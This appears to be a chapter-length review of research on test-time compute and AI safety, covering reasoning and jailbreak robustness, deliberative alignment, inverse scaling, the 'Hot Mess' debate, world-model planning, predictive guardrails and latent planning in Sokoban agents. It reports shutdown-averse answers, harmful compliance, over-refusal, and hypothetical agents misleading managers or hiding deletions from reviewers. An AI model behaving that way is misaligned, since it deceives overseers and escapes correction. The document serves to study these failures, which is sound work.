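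In some tests, a little extra reasoning made attacks more successful at first. The model needs some computation to do what the attacker wants, just as it does for the user's task. For instance, if the attacker wants it to output the right answer multiplied by seven, it first has to find the right answer.

Longer reasoning was a much less reliable defence against attacks when the rules were unclear. When attackers asked for help with wrongdoing, they could often find a wording that did not plainly break OpenAI's policy, and their success rate did not always fall as the model reasoned for longer. Human graders also disagreed about some answers. When someone asks about plagiarising academic work, for example, it is hard to separate general information from practical help.

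Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unfamiliar case, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law. The model also has to know the policy and distinguish its user's instructions from other text, and the study doesn't address either ability.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) took up the question six months later and pointed out that reasoning chains can leak by accident and that attackers can sometimes extract them. A model may therefore put private information at risk by writing it into a chain, even if the final answer leaves it out.

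OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview and o1-mini. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested later models in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, where the misleading input came from a mistaken clinician instead of an attacker. They asked models for possible diagnoses in 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then supplied a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, and many of the configurations differed only in how much reasoning they allowed.

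Working alone without reasoning, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time, and the misleading input cut that by 10.4 percentage points. At higher reasoning settings, it did better alone, reaching up to 82.5%, and the misleading input cut its score by only 1.7 to 4.4 points. The open-weight model Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6 to 4.9 points with no clear pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either its low or high setting.

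The clinician's notes also recommended harmful next steps. Lopez and colleagues found that, across the model families, models did not consistently repeat fewer of them when they reasoned longer. Even at its highest setting, GPT-5 repeated 26% of the recommendations that doctors had rated as potentially fatal. Parallel sampling worked better. The researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%.

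### Refusing harmful requests

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to use the chain of thought for safety decisions, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It first generates example chains of thought by giving a model its written safety rules along with a request. It then trains on those examples with the rules removed, so that the model learns to recall and apply the relevant rule. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, with a second model grading the answers against the rules. This training may account for part of the improvement in o1's responses to harmful requests, which OpenAI credited to the model's reasoning about the rules.

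Models can still behave unsafely after the training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the base model, the network before the training, and uses that link to make answers safer at test time.

It is harder to establish whether the reasoning itself changes the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They included the harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

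The researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity at the very start of the reasoning chain to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance) was 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine, so early predictability is not a fault in itself. It would be a problem if later reasoning could not correct a bad start.

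To test that, they cut each chain off after its first 20% and sampled eight answers from that point. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, then 4q(1 − q) measures how much the answers disagree. It is zero when all eight agree and about 0.44 when one differs, and it would average 0.875 for eight coin flips. The average was below 0.2 for all four models. The models often wrote passages that seemed to weigh both sides, but in about 74% of them the outcome was already nearly settled.

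Turning reasoning on left a model's usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Where the decision did change, three models became more compliant, so they refused fewer harmless requests but also helped with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, became less compliant, so none of the four improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Ri and colleagues also tried several methods meant to make models deliberate about safety, and found that they mostly increased refusals, including of harmless requests.

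In two other studies of small models, longer reasoning came with worse behaviour. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that a measure of alignment degradation rose from 7.3% to 16.6% in Qwen3-8B, and from 3.1% to 5.4% in the larger Qwen3-14B, as the reasoning length increased from zero to 4,096. Accuracy on ordinary inputs improved over the same range, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed the degradation.

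*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied the effects of training ordinary models to reason. Before this training, neither of its two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, used extended thinking. After it, the smaller model used extended thinking in 46% of responses and the larger one in 60%, and around 40% of those responses were harmful. In some chains of thought, the model identified a request as harmful and complied anyway.

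The study's remedy was a training penalty on changes to the network associated with unsafe behaviour. It helped both models, but in different ways. The smaller model came to use extended thinking in every response, and the harmful share of those responses fell from 42% to 10%, although the reasoning that led to the final answers did not become safer. The larger model used extended thinking in only 18% of responses, and about 40% of those were still harmful. Harmful responses with extended thinking fell from about 24% to 8% of all its responses, and the model went back to behaving much as it had before it learned to reason.

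These results suggest that extra reasoning helps most when a model has a clear rule and is capable enough to apply it. It helps less when the decision depends on a judgement about harm, and training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training. However, most of the evidence for harm comes from small open-weight models, and companies may train their largest models differently.

### When more reasoning gives worse answers

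Inverse scaling means that performance falls as compute rises. Gema and colleagues built tasks to look for it in nine reasoning models. In controlled tests, they varied the length of reasoning by asking for larger or smaller budgets. In natural tests, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter chains of reasoning with the longer ones.

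The simplest task was counting. In one example from Gema and colleagues, a question mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle about the probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning because it kept trying to use the irrelevant probability. In natural tests with five such distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and its accuracy improved with more reasoning in controlled tests where the distraction was computer code.

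Familiar wording could also mislead the models. The researchers disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday. The actual question was only how many rooms there were, but the models recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. Adding distractions tended to improve accuracy here because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

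In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seemed plausible but predicted little. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this.

The last capability task used logic puzzles in which the model must work out who has which job, house or pet from a list of clues. In the longest natural chains, the model often tested one hypothesis after another and doubted correct deductions. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer in the natural tests, but the controlled results were mixed. Claude Opus 4's accuracy, for instance, rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning budget grew.

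When a model chooses its own reasoning length, it may write a long chain because it is already confused, in which case cutting the budget would not help. The controlled tests give better evidence about what a larger budget does. They show clear harm on some tasks, including the counting questions with Claude Opus 4, but less consistently than the uncontrolled tests. The researchers also designed their tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

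In one set of safety questions, Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about people shutting them down, usually with a choice between accepting it and objecting. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% or 72%.

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often said it was reluctant to stop interacting with people and helping them. It also often questioned whether this preference was real or simulated, which the researchers consider less worrying than a firm wish to survive.

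These answers are stated preferences, not actions. They showed the clearest trend the researchers found among 15 safety-related tasks, and most of the others gave flat or noisy results. The researchers conclude only that such effects depend on the model and the task, and that developers should therefore test safety at several reasoning lengths. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models. The 2026 studies described above test other behaviours, so they don't show whether the newer models share these weaknesses.

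### Consistent and inconsistent errors

One fear about more capable AI is that a system will pursue the wrong goal consistently and plan well enough to achieve it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether errors look like that when models reason for longer. They ran each model many times on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split its errors into two parts:

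error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Suppose an agent should put 100 litres in a tank. If it always puts in 104, its bias is 4, its variance is zero and its average squared error is 16. If it puts in 96 half the time and 104 the other half, its average is 100, so its bias is zero and its average squared error, still 16, comes entirely from variance.

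The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the agent that always puts in 104 and 1 for the agent that alternates. For multiple-choice questions, they use a related formula based on the probabilities the model gives each answer. For software tasks, they compare which tests the model's code passed on each attempt.

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software bugs, and the kind of safety questionnaire that Gema and colleagues used. In every setting, the models' errors were more inconsistent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks were also harder, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more inconsistent.

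When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, however, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This experiment is the more relevant one for a developer choosing a budget, and it suggests that extra reasoning does not in itself make errors more erratic. The researchers think a larger budget may give models more chances to backtrack and correct mistakes.

Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence more predictably. With E attempts, the variance falls to 1/E of its original value while the bias stays the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.5 and error-incoherence to 33%. Most of the remaining error is bias, which averaging doesn't remove. The method also suits answers better than actions, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

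Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals. Bias can arise because a model fails to pursue the goal it was trained on, or because developers trained it on the wrong goal. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias should both shrink, leaving badly chosen goals as the main source of error. The researchers therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and on how to specify goals correctly.

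Critics dispute how relevant this is to dangerous planning. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a ratio is the wrong measure, because a very capable model could make tiny errors that are almost all variance and so score close to 1 while remaining extremely effective. RobertM also objects that the study provides little evidence about a model that behaves well during tests to hide its aims, since it would make no relevant errors to measure.

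One of the researchers replied in the discussion below RobertM's post that high variance would still be good news, because if a high-variance model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, its copies would be less likely to pursue the same goal or to stick with it over time. The researcher also argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if the test includes a situation where the model acts on its aims, but none of these benchmarks was built to find such a situation.

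Another objection concerns the comparison of long and short attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then disagree with each other more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that a single measure of incoherence combines problems with different causes and remedies.

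The evidence about model size is also mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for before they could reach it reliably. RobertM replies that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence about a capable system with the wrong aim.

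The researchers accepted part of the criticism and revised their blog post. A defender of the study in the same discussion called it "extremely weak evidence" that confusion will be a bigger problem than scheming in far more advanced systems. The argument is that a capable system with a fixed wrong goal should fail the same way each time, so inconsistent failures count somewhat against the system having such a goal.

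These findings are weaker evidence against the danger from a single long run. An agent could choose a different bad plan each time it starts and still carry out each plan competently to the end. One of the researchers acknowledged that the study did not measure whether errors are consistent within one run.

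## Searching through simulated outcomes

A system can also use compute to predict where different actions would lead before it takes any of them. It proposes some actions, uses its world model to predict the results of each, scores those results, and carries out the first action of the best plan. Then it observes what actually happened and repeats the process. With more compute, it can consider more candidate actions, predict further ahead or replan more often.

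Replanning corrects a wrong prediction only after the agent has acted on it. If the agent booking trains to Vienna buys the first ticket and then finds that the night train is full, it can look for another connection, but it may not get a refund.

### Tree search step by step

The simplest planners compare a fixed list of plans. Monte Carlo tree search builds its list as it searches, so that most of the compute goes to promising plans. DeepMind's AlphaZero used tree search to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with the exact rules of each game as its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which had to learn its world model without being given the rules.

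The search grows a tree from the current position, with a branch for each possible action. For each action, it records the number of visits (N), the average value of the outcomes it led to (Q), and the prior probability (P) that the neural network assigned to it before any search. Each simulated rollout has four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

During selection, the search starts at the current position and follows the action with the highest value of

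Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where T is the total number of visits to all the actions available there. It does the same at the next position, and continues until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. Q favours actions that have led to good outcomes so far. The other term is a bonus for actions that the network rates highly but the search has barely explored. In MuZero, c = 1.25 + ln((T + 19,653)/19,652), which is still only about 1.3 after a thousand visits.

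Here is an invented position after 100 visits:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.3 | 16 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Move A has the best average, but the search picks B because it has tried B only four times.

Expansion adds the new position to the tree. AlphaZero computed this position from the rules, while MuZero used a network to predict it and any points scored in reaching it. During evaluation, a network estimates how good the new position is and assigns prior probabilities to the actions available there.

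Backup passes the result back along the path and updates the averages. If the rollout through B ends with a value of 0.2, B's average falls to (4 × 0.50 + 0.2)/5 = 0.44 and its total to 0.65, so the next rollout goes through C. When the budget runs out, the system usually plays the move with the most visits.

In games that award points during play, backup adds up the predicted points and the final estimate, multiplying each by a discount γ for every step into the future. MuZero used γ = 0.997 for Atari games, so a point 230 decisions away counted half as much as an immediate one. This discount limits the goal horizon, and a larger search does not change that limit.

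MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. DeepMind trained its world model to predict only points, good moves and the value of positions, without requiring it to reproduce the board. The positions it simulates are therefore lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to a person.

MuZero is also an early example of what Tillman calls compute extrapolation. In training, it used 800 rollouts per move in board games, which took about a tenth of a second in Go. When the researchers let it search for up to ten seconds per move, it still matched a search that used the exact rules. In Atari, it trained with 50 rollouts per move, and its scores stopped rising at about 100 rollouts and then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its world model was less accurate for Atari.

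### How budget buys planning depth

Suppose there are 30 options at every step, roughly as many as in a typical chess position. Trying every sequence of d steps takes 30^d rollouts, so a budget of R rollouts reaches a depth of

d = ln R / ln 30

A thousand rollouts reach about two steps ahead and a million reach about four, so a thousandfold increase in rollouts adds only two steps. If a good prior narrows the options to three, the same numbers of rollouts reach about six and twelve steps. Better training can therefore triple the planning depth for the same number of rollouts. A system that simulates only one option per step can look a thousand times further ahead with a thousand times the compute, but it has no other plan to compare with that one.

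Narrowing the options can eliminate the best plan. If the prior keeps the best action 95% of the time at each step, it keeps all twelve steps of the best plan only 54% of the time. It can discard a rare but disastrous consequence in the same way. Tree search reduces this problem because the bonus for a rarely tried action keeps growing as the search visits the others.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that agents based on language models face the same choice between shallow lookahead, which takes little compute, and deeper search, which takes exponentially more. Some systems adjust the depth to the task, including Imagine-then-Plan, which *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes.

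*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search can replace training. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute. A player with a hundredth of the training compute would therefore need about 225 times as much search to play equally well. This trade-off holds only until the better-trained player needs no search.

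Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare for all of them. Search must be repeated on every move, so whether to add search or training depends on how much the system will be used. These numbers come from one small game with exact rules. When the world model is only approximate, extra search may stop helping much earlier, as it did for MuZero in Atari.

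### Agents that predict before they act

Language models contain a lot of knowledge about what usually happens after a given action or event, so developers began to use them as world models. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) traces this to RAP, a 2023 system that searched over a language model's predictions. WebDreamer, a later web agent, prompted the model to predict the page that each possible action would lead to, then scored the predicted pages. It raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26% to 37%.

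Agents that operate a screen now commonly follow a similar routine, described in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026). The agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the next screen for each, and a separate scorer picks the action whose predicted screen looks most useful.

*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a predictor for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. One network describes in words what an action would change, and an image model then draws the next screenshot. An agent asked to add a password to a workbook can compare the predicted result of clicking "Protect Workbook" with the predicted results of other clicks. The gains were small. GPT-4o's task score rose from 0.456 to 0.472, and that of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.390 to 0.419. Agents usually did worse with both the written description and the picture than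 with the picture alone. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.409 with both and 0.436 with no world model.

An agent can also simulate an entire plan. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the agent drafts a series of tool calls, revises it using simulated results, and selects a final plan to execute.

Alibaba's Qwen Team trained the world model *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, web browsers and Android phones. A judge model compared its predictions with what really happened and gave the larger version 58.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4, which had no such specialised training, scored 58.3. No model scored above 38 on predicting web search results, the hardest category. The Qwen Team used the system mainly to create practice environments for training other agents, so these scores don't measure how much it would help an agent choose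 its next action.

Even a perfect simulator may not help an agent that uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment where they could try out actions. Some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and most, except the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with access to it. The models were poor at deciding when to simulate and at interpreting the results.

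Chen and Chen asked whether simulations help because they are accurate. They took 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and calculated the best action for each. Three open models then scored four candidate actions at each decision, while the researchers varied a note attached to each action. Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 percentage points when the notes gave the true result, but changed by at most 1.2 points when they gave the model's own prediction.

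The models did use the predictions, since accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points when the researchers swapped them between candidates. But the predictions added little that was both true and new. Llama-8B, the smallest model, predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The two larger models predicted failures better, but mostly for actions they had already ranked last. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when it read a stronger model's predictions.

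Over whole games, though, self-simulation raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as showing it the true results did, even though two-thirds of the objects it predicted it would find were not there. A note repeating what the agent had last seen in each place produced two-thirds of the gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from repeating information the model had already received. The study tested only one-step lookahead, with extended reasoning switched off in Qwen-27B, so stronger reasoning models might make better use of their predictions.

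### When more search makes plans worse

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) states that adding a "reasonably accurate" world model to any agent leaves it no worse off, and makes it better whenever simulation identifies an improvement. The practical value of this theoretical claim depends largely on how accurate the model has to be.

Small errors accumulate over a long plan. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the rest, a ten-step prediction is right 60% of the time and a twenty-step one 36%. Many errors are harmless, such as predicting the wrong colour for a button. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) distinguishes these from errors that change the decision, and points out that each additional imagined step is another chance to make a decision-changing error.

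Searching more widely causes a different problem, even at a fixed depth. Suppose one plan in 10,000 looks excellent only because the world model is wrong about it. A planner that samples 300 plans at random has a 3% chance of including such a plan, and one that samples 9,000 has a 59% chance. If that plan scores above all the others, the planner will choose it. Best-of-n sampling chooses answers that a reward model overrates for the same reason.

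Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples the next 300 from around those. After every round, they ran the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked. In a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted results kept improving.

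In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was 8% or less. In the two-room task, the planner's own score gave almost no warning of failure. It would correctly rank a plan that worked against one that didn't only 51% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped in that task. It didn't help in a task where a robot arm moved a cube, because the planner could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the world model mispredicted.

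Tian and colleagues repaired the planner without retraining the world model. They trained a small network to infer which actions would lead from one state to the next, and they lowered a plan's score when the inferred actions differed from the planned ones. Their world models predict one state for every five actions, so the network checks only the sum of the five. The penalty raised the success rate in the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time in their tests. Some of the original failures came from incorrect labels in the training data, and a world model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

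More search helped in other experiments. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that both wider search and more frequent replanning raised success rates with the same scoring rule. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, one large search succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 36% for repeated small searches. In a maze task, repeated small searches succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 77% for one large search, while scoring about a fifth as many action sequences.

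These results are compatible if planners fail for different reasons. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) splits the failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = model error + search error

Model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could reach with the same world model and budget, and search error is the rest of the failure rate. If a new planner cuts failures from 40% to 15% without changing the world model or budget, search error made up at least 25 percentage points of the original rate.

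*Search or Scoring?* (2026) diagnoses why a planner failed by checking how it scores an action sequence known to work. If that sequence scores better than the planner's own choice, the search missed it, and a larger search might find it. If it scores worse, the planner would reject it even if the search found it, and a larger search can make the results worse by finding more overrated plans. On Push-T, storing the world model's numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, moved a planner from one kind of failure to the other.

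A developer can't assume that a planner which improves up to one compute budget will keep improving at ten times that budget. Executing plans made at several budgets would show whether it does, but the developer needs a safe place to do so.

### People's reactions in the search

When a system predicts the consequences of its actions, it can include people's reactions in those predictions. Suppose an agent needs a manager to approve a purchase. It could draft twenty requests, predict the manager's reply to each, and send the one most likely to be approved. If leaving out an awkward fact makes approval more likely, and the score doesn't penalise the omission, the search will favour the misleading request. More test-time compute makes such a request easier to find, even though the agent's objective hasn't changed.

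Researchers have built systems that plan this way. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (2021) presents one that uses tree search to choose which review to show a person in each round of a game. The search uses one model to predict the person's decision and another to predict the system's future payoff. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021), a similar search chooses arguments using a model of the listener's beliefs and concerns. Both systems were given the task of persuading, so they are evidence that the method can be built, but not that a general-purpose agent would start using it unprompted.

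A search could use predictions about oversight in the same way. If an agent predicts that a reviewer will stop its task after noticing a deleted file, it can avoid the interruption by keeping the file or by making the deletion harder to notice. Which plan it chooses depends on how the plans are scored and which options it considers.

### Simulation as a safety check

The same predictions can also help prevent harm. Most guardrails, which are separate checks on an agent's actions, judge an action by how it looks at the time, so they can miss delayed damage. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades Python to get one project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but it breaks other software that needed the old version.

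SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate result and its likely effect on the rest of the task, then compares the predictions with a list of safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the guardrail blocks the action, explains the problem and prompts the agent to revise its plan. SafePred describes long-term effects in general terms instead of simulating each step, because the researchers consider long rollouts unreliable on a changing screen.

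With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with safety risks. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, the share rose from 55% to 98%. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that does not predict consequences, reached 93% on both. SafePred also raised the share of tasks completed from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63% to 98% on WASP.

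It is less clear how much of this came from prediction. When each guardrail only had to label individual steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. But on tasks with delayed risks, removing the long-term predictions lowered rule-following to about 93%, the same as with no guardrail.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with four newer models. In one version, the agent could request a prediction. This changed safety on digital office tasks by −3.4 to +2.6 points. On household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction. In the other version, a guardrail modelled on systems such as SafePred checked actions before execution and could block them. The table shows each model's scores, out of 100, without and with that guardrail.

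| Agent model | Rule-following, digital tasks | Completion, digital tasks | Confirmed safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The blocking guardrail made every model follow the rules better on digital tasks, but it raised safe success on household tasks for only one of the four. It also used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks and three times as many on household ones. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise lists heavy resource use per action as a drawback of guardrails that use language models to look ahead.

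Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded tasks and found that several missed many more risks beyond the first step, where a predictive guardrail should be most useful. Overall accuracy could hide this because most actions are safe. If only 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a wrong prediction can also do harm by making an unsafe action look acceptable. In one of the recorded tasks, the agent went ahead without further checks after a prediction of zero risk.

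Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the guardrail's feedback with irrelevant text raised the rule-following score by a further 3.5 points and cut completion by 10.5 points. Completely inverting the predictions produced the highest rule-following score, 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail's safety score means little without its completion score.

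A final experiment replaced the predictions with real results by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. Rule-following was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and completion was slightly lower. The agent still broke rules later in the task even when it knew exactly what its next action would do.

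## Planning inside the network

Most of the planners described so far ran a search that developers had built. A network can also learn to look ahead in the calculations between its input and its output, without a search program or written reasoning, so someone who read everything it wrote would still miss the plan.

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for hidden plans. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as which way an agent will move ten steps from now. Ri and colleagues used one to predict refusals from the start of a chain of reasoning. The probe has a list of weights w for each possible answer. It multiplies each weight by the matching activation in h and adds the products to get a score, w · h, then predicts the answer with the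 highest score.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though printing even numbers takes no planning.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. The simplest kind adds the probe's weight vector for an answer, w, to the activations, h, which raises the probe's score for that answer by w · w. If the probe's answer is "left" and researchers push the activations towards "right", an agent that relies on the plan should go right. A large enough disturbance can alter behaviour for other reasons, so careful researchers also test random changes of similar size.

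### Thinking time in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels by reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network was recurrent, so it carried information from one step to the next. The main version also ran its three layers three times before every move.

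After training, the researchers made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network gained nothing. Guez and colleagues treated good use of extra time as one sign of planning, along with coping with new situations and learning from little data. Learned shortcuts might produce the same signs, so behaviour alone could not show whether the agent was planning.

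*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network of the same design. For every square, the researchers' probes predicted which direction the agent would next enter from and which direction it would next push a box off. Drawn as arrows, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the arrows first followed a blocked route and then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra passes through its layers, the arrows came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

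To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. By changing its activations, they made it walk the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed, and push the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes had the same effect in about 30% of walking levels and 4% to 32% of box-pushing levels. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking time around when the plans became readable.

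In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. On the levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, it had been pushing its first box onto a target too early. A probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Interventions sent a box in the chosen direction 49% of the time, and could send it in at least one of the three alternative directions 83% of the time.

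The agent also sometimes gained thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, and they improved about 60% faster during circles than at other times. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions with an option to wait at a smaller penalty, the agents replaced many of the circles with waiting. A cap on computation per action would not have prevented this, because the agent got its extra computation by taking more actions.

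A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. It identifies grids of activations, shaped like the board, that each represent movement in one direction. The network's weights extend a path through these grids one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace them. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a world model without being given one. Clearing the stored values from 37 randomly chosen path grids cut the success rate by 41%, compared with 11% for 37 grids that did not store paths.

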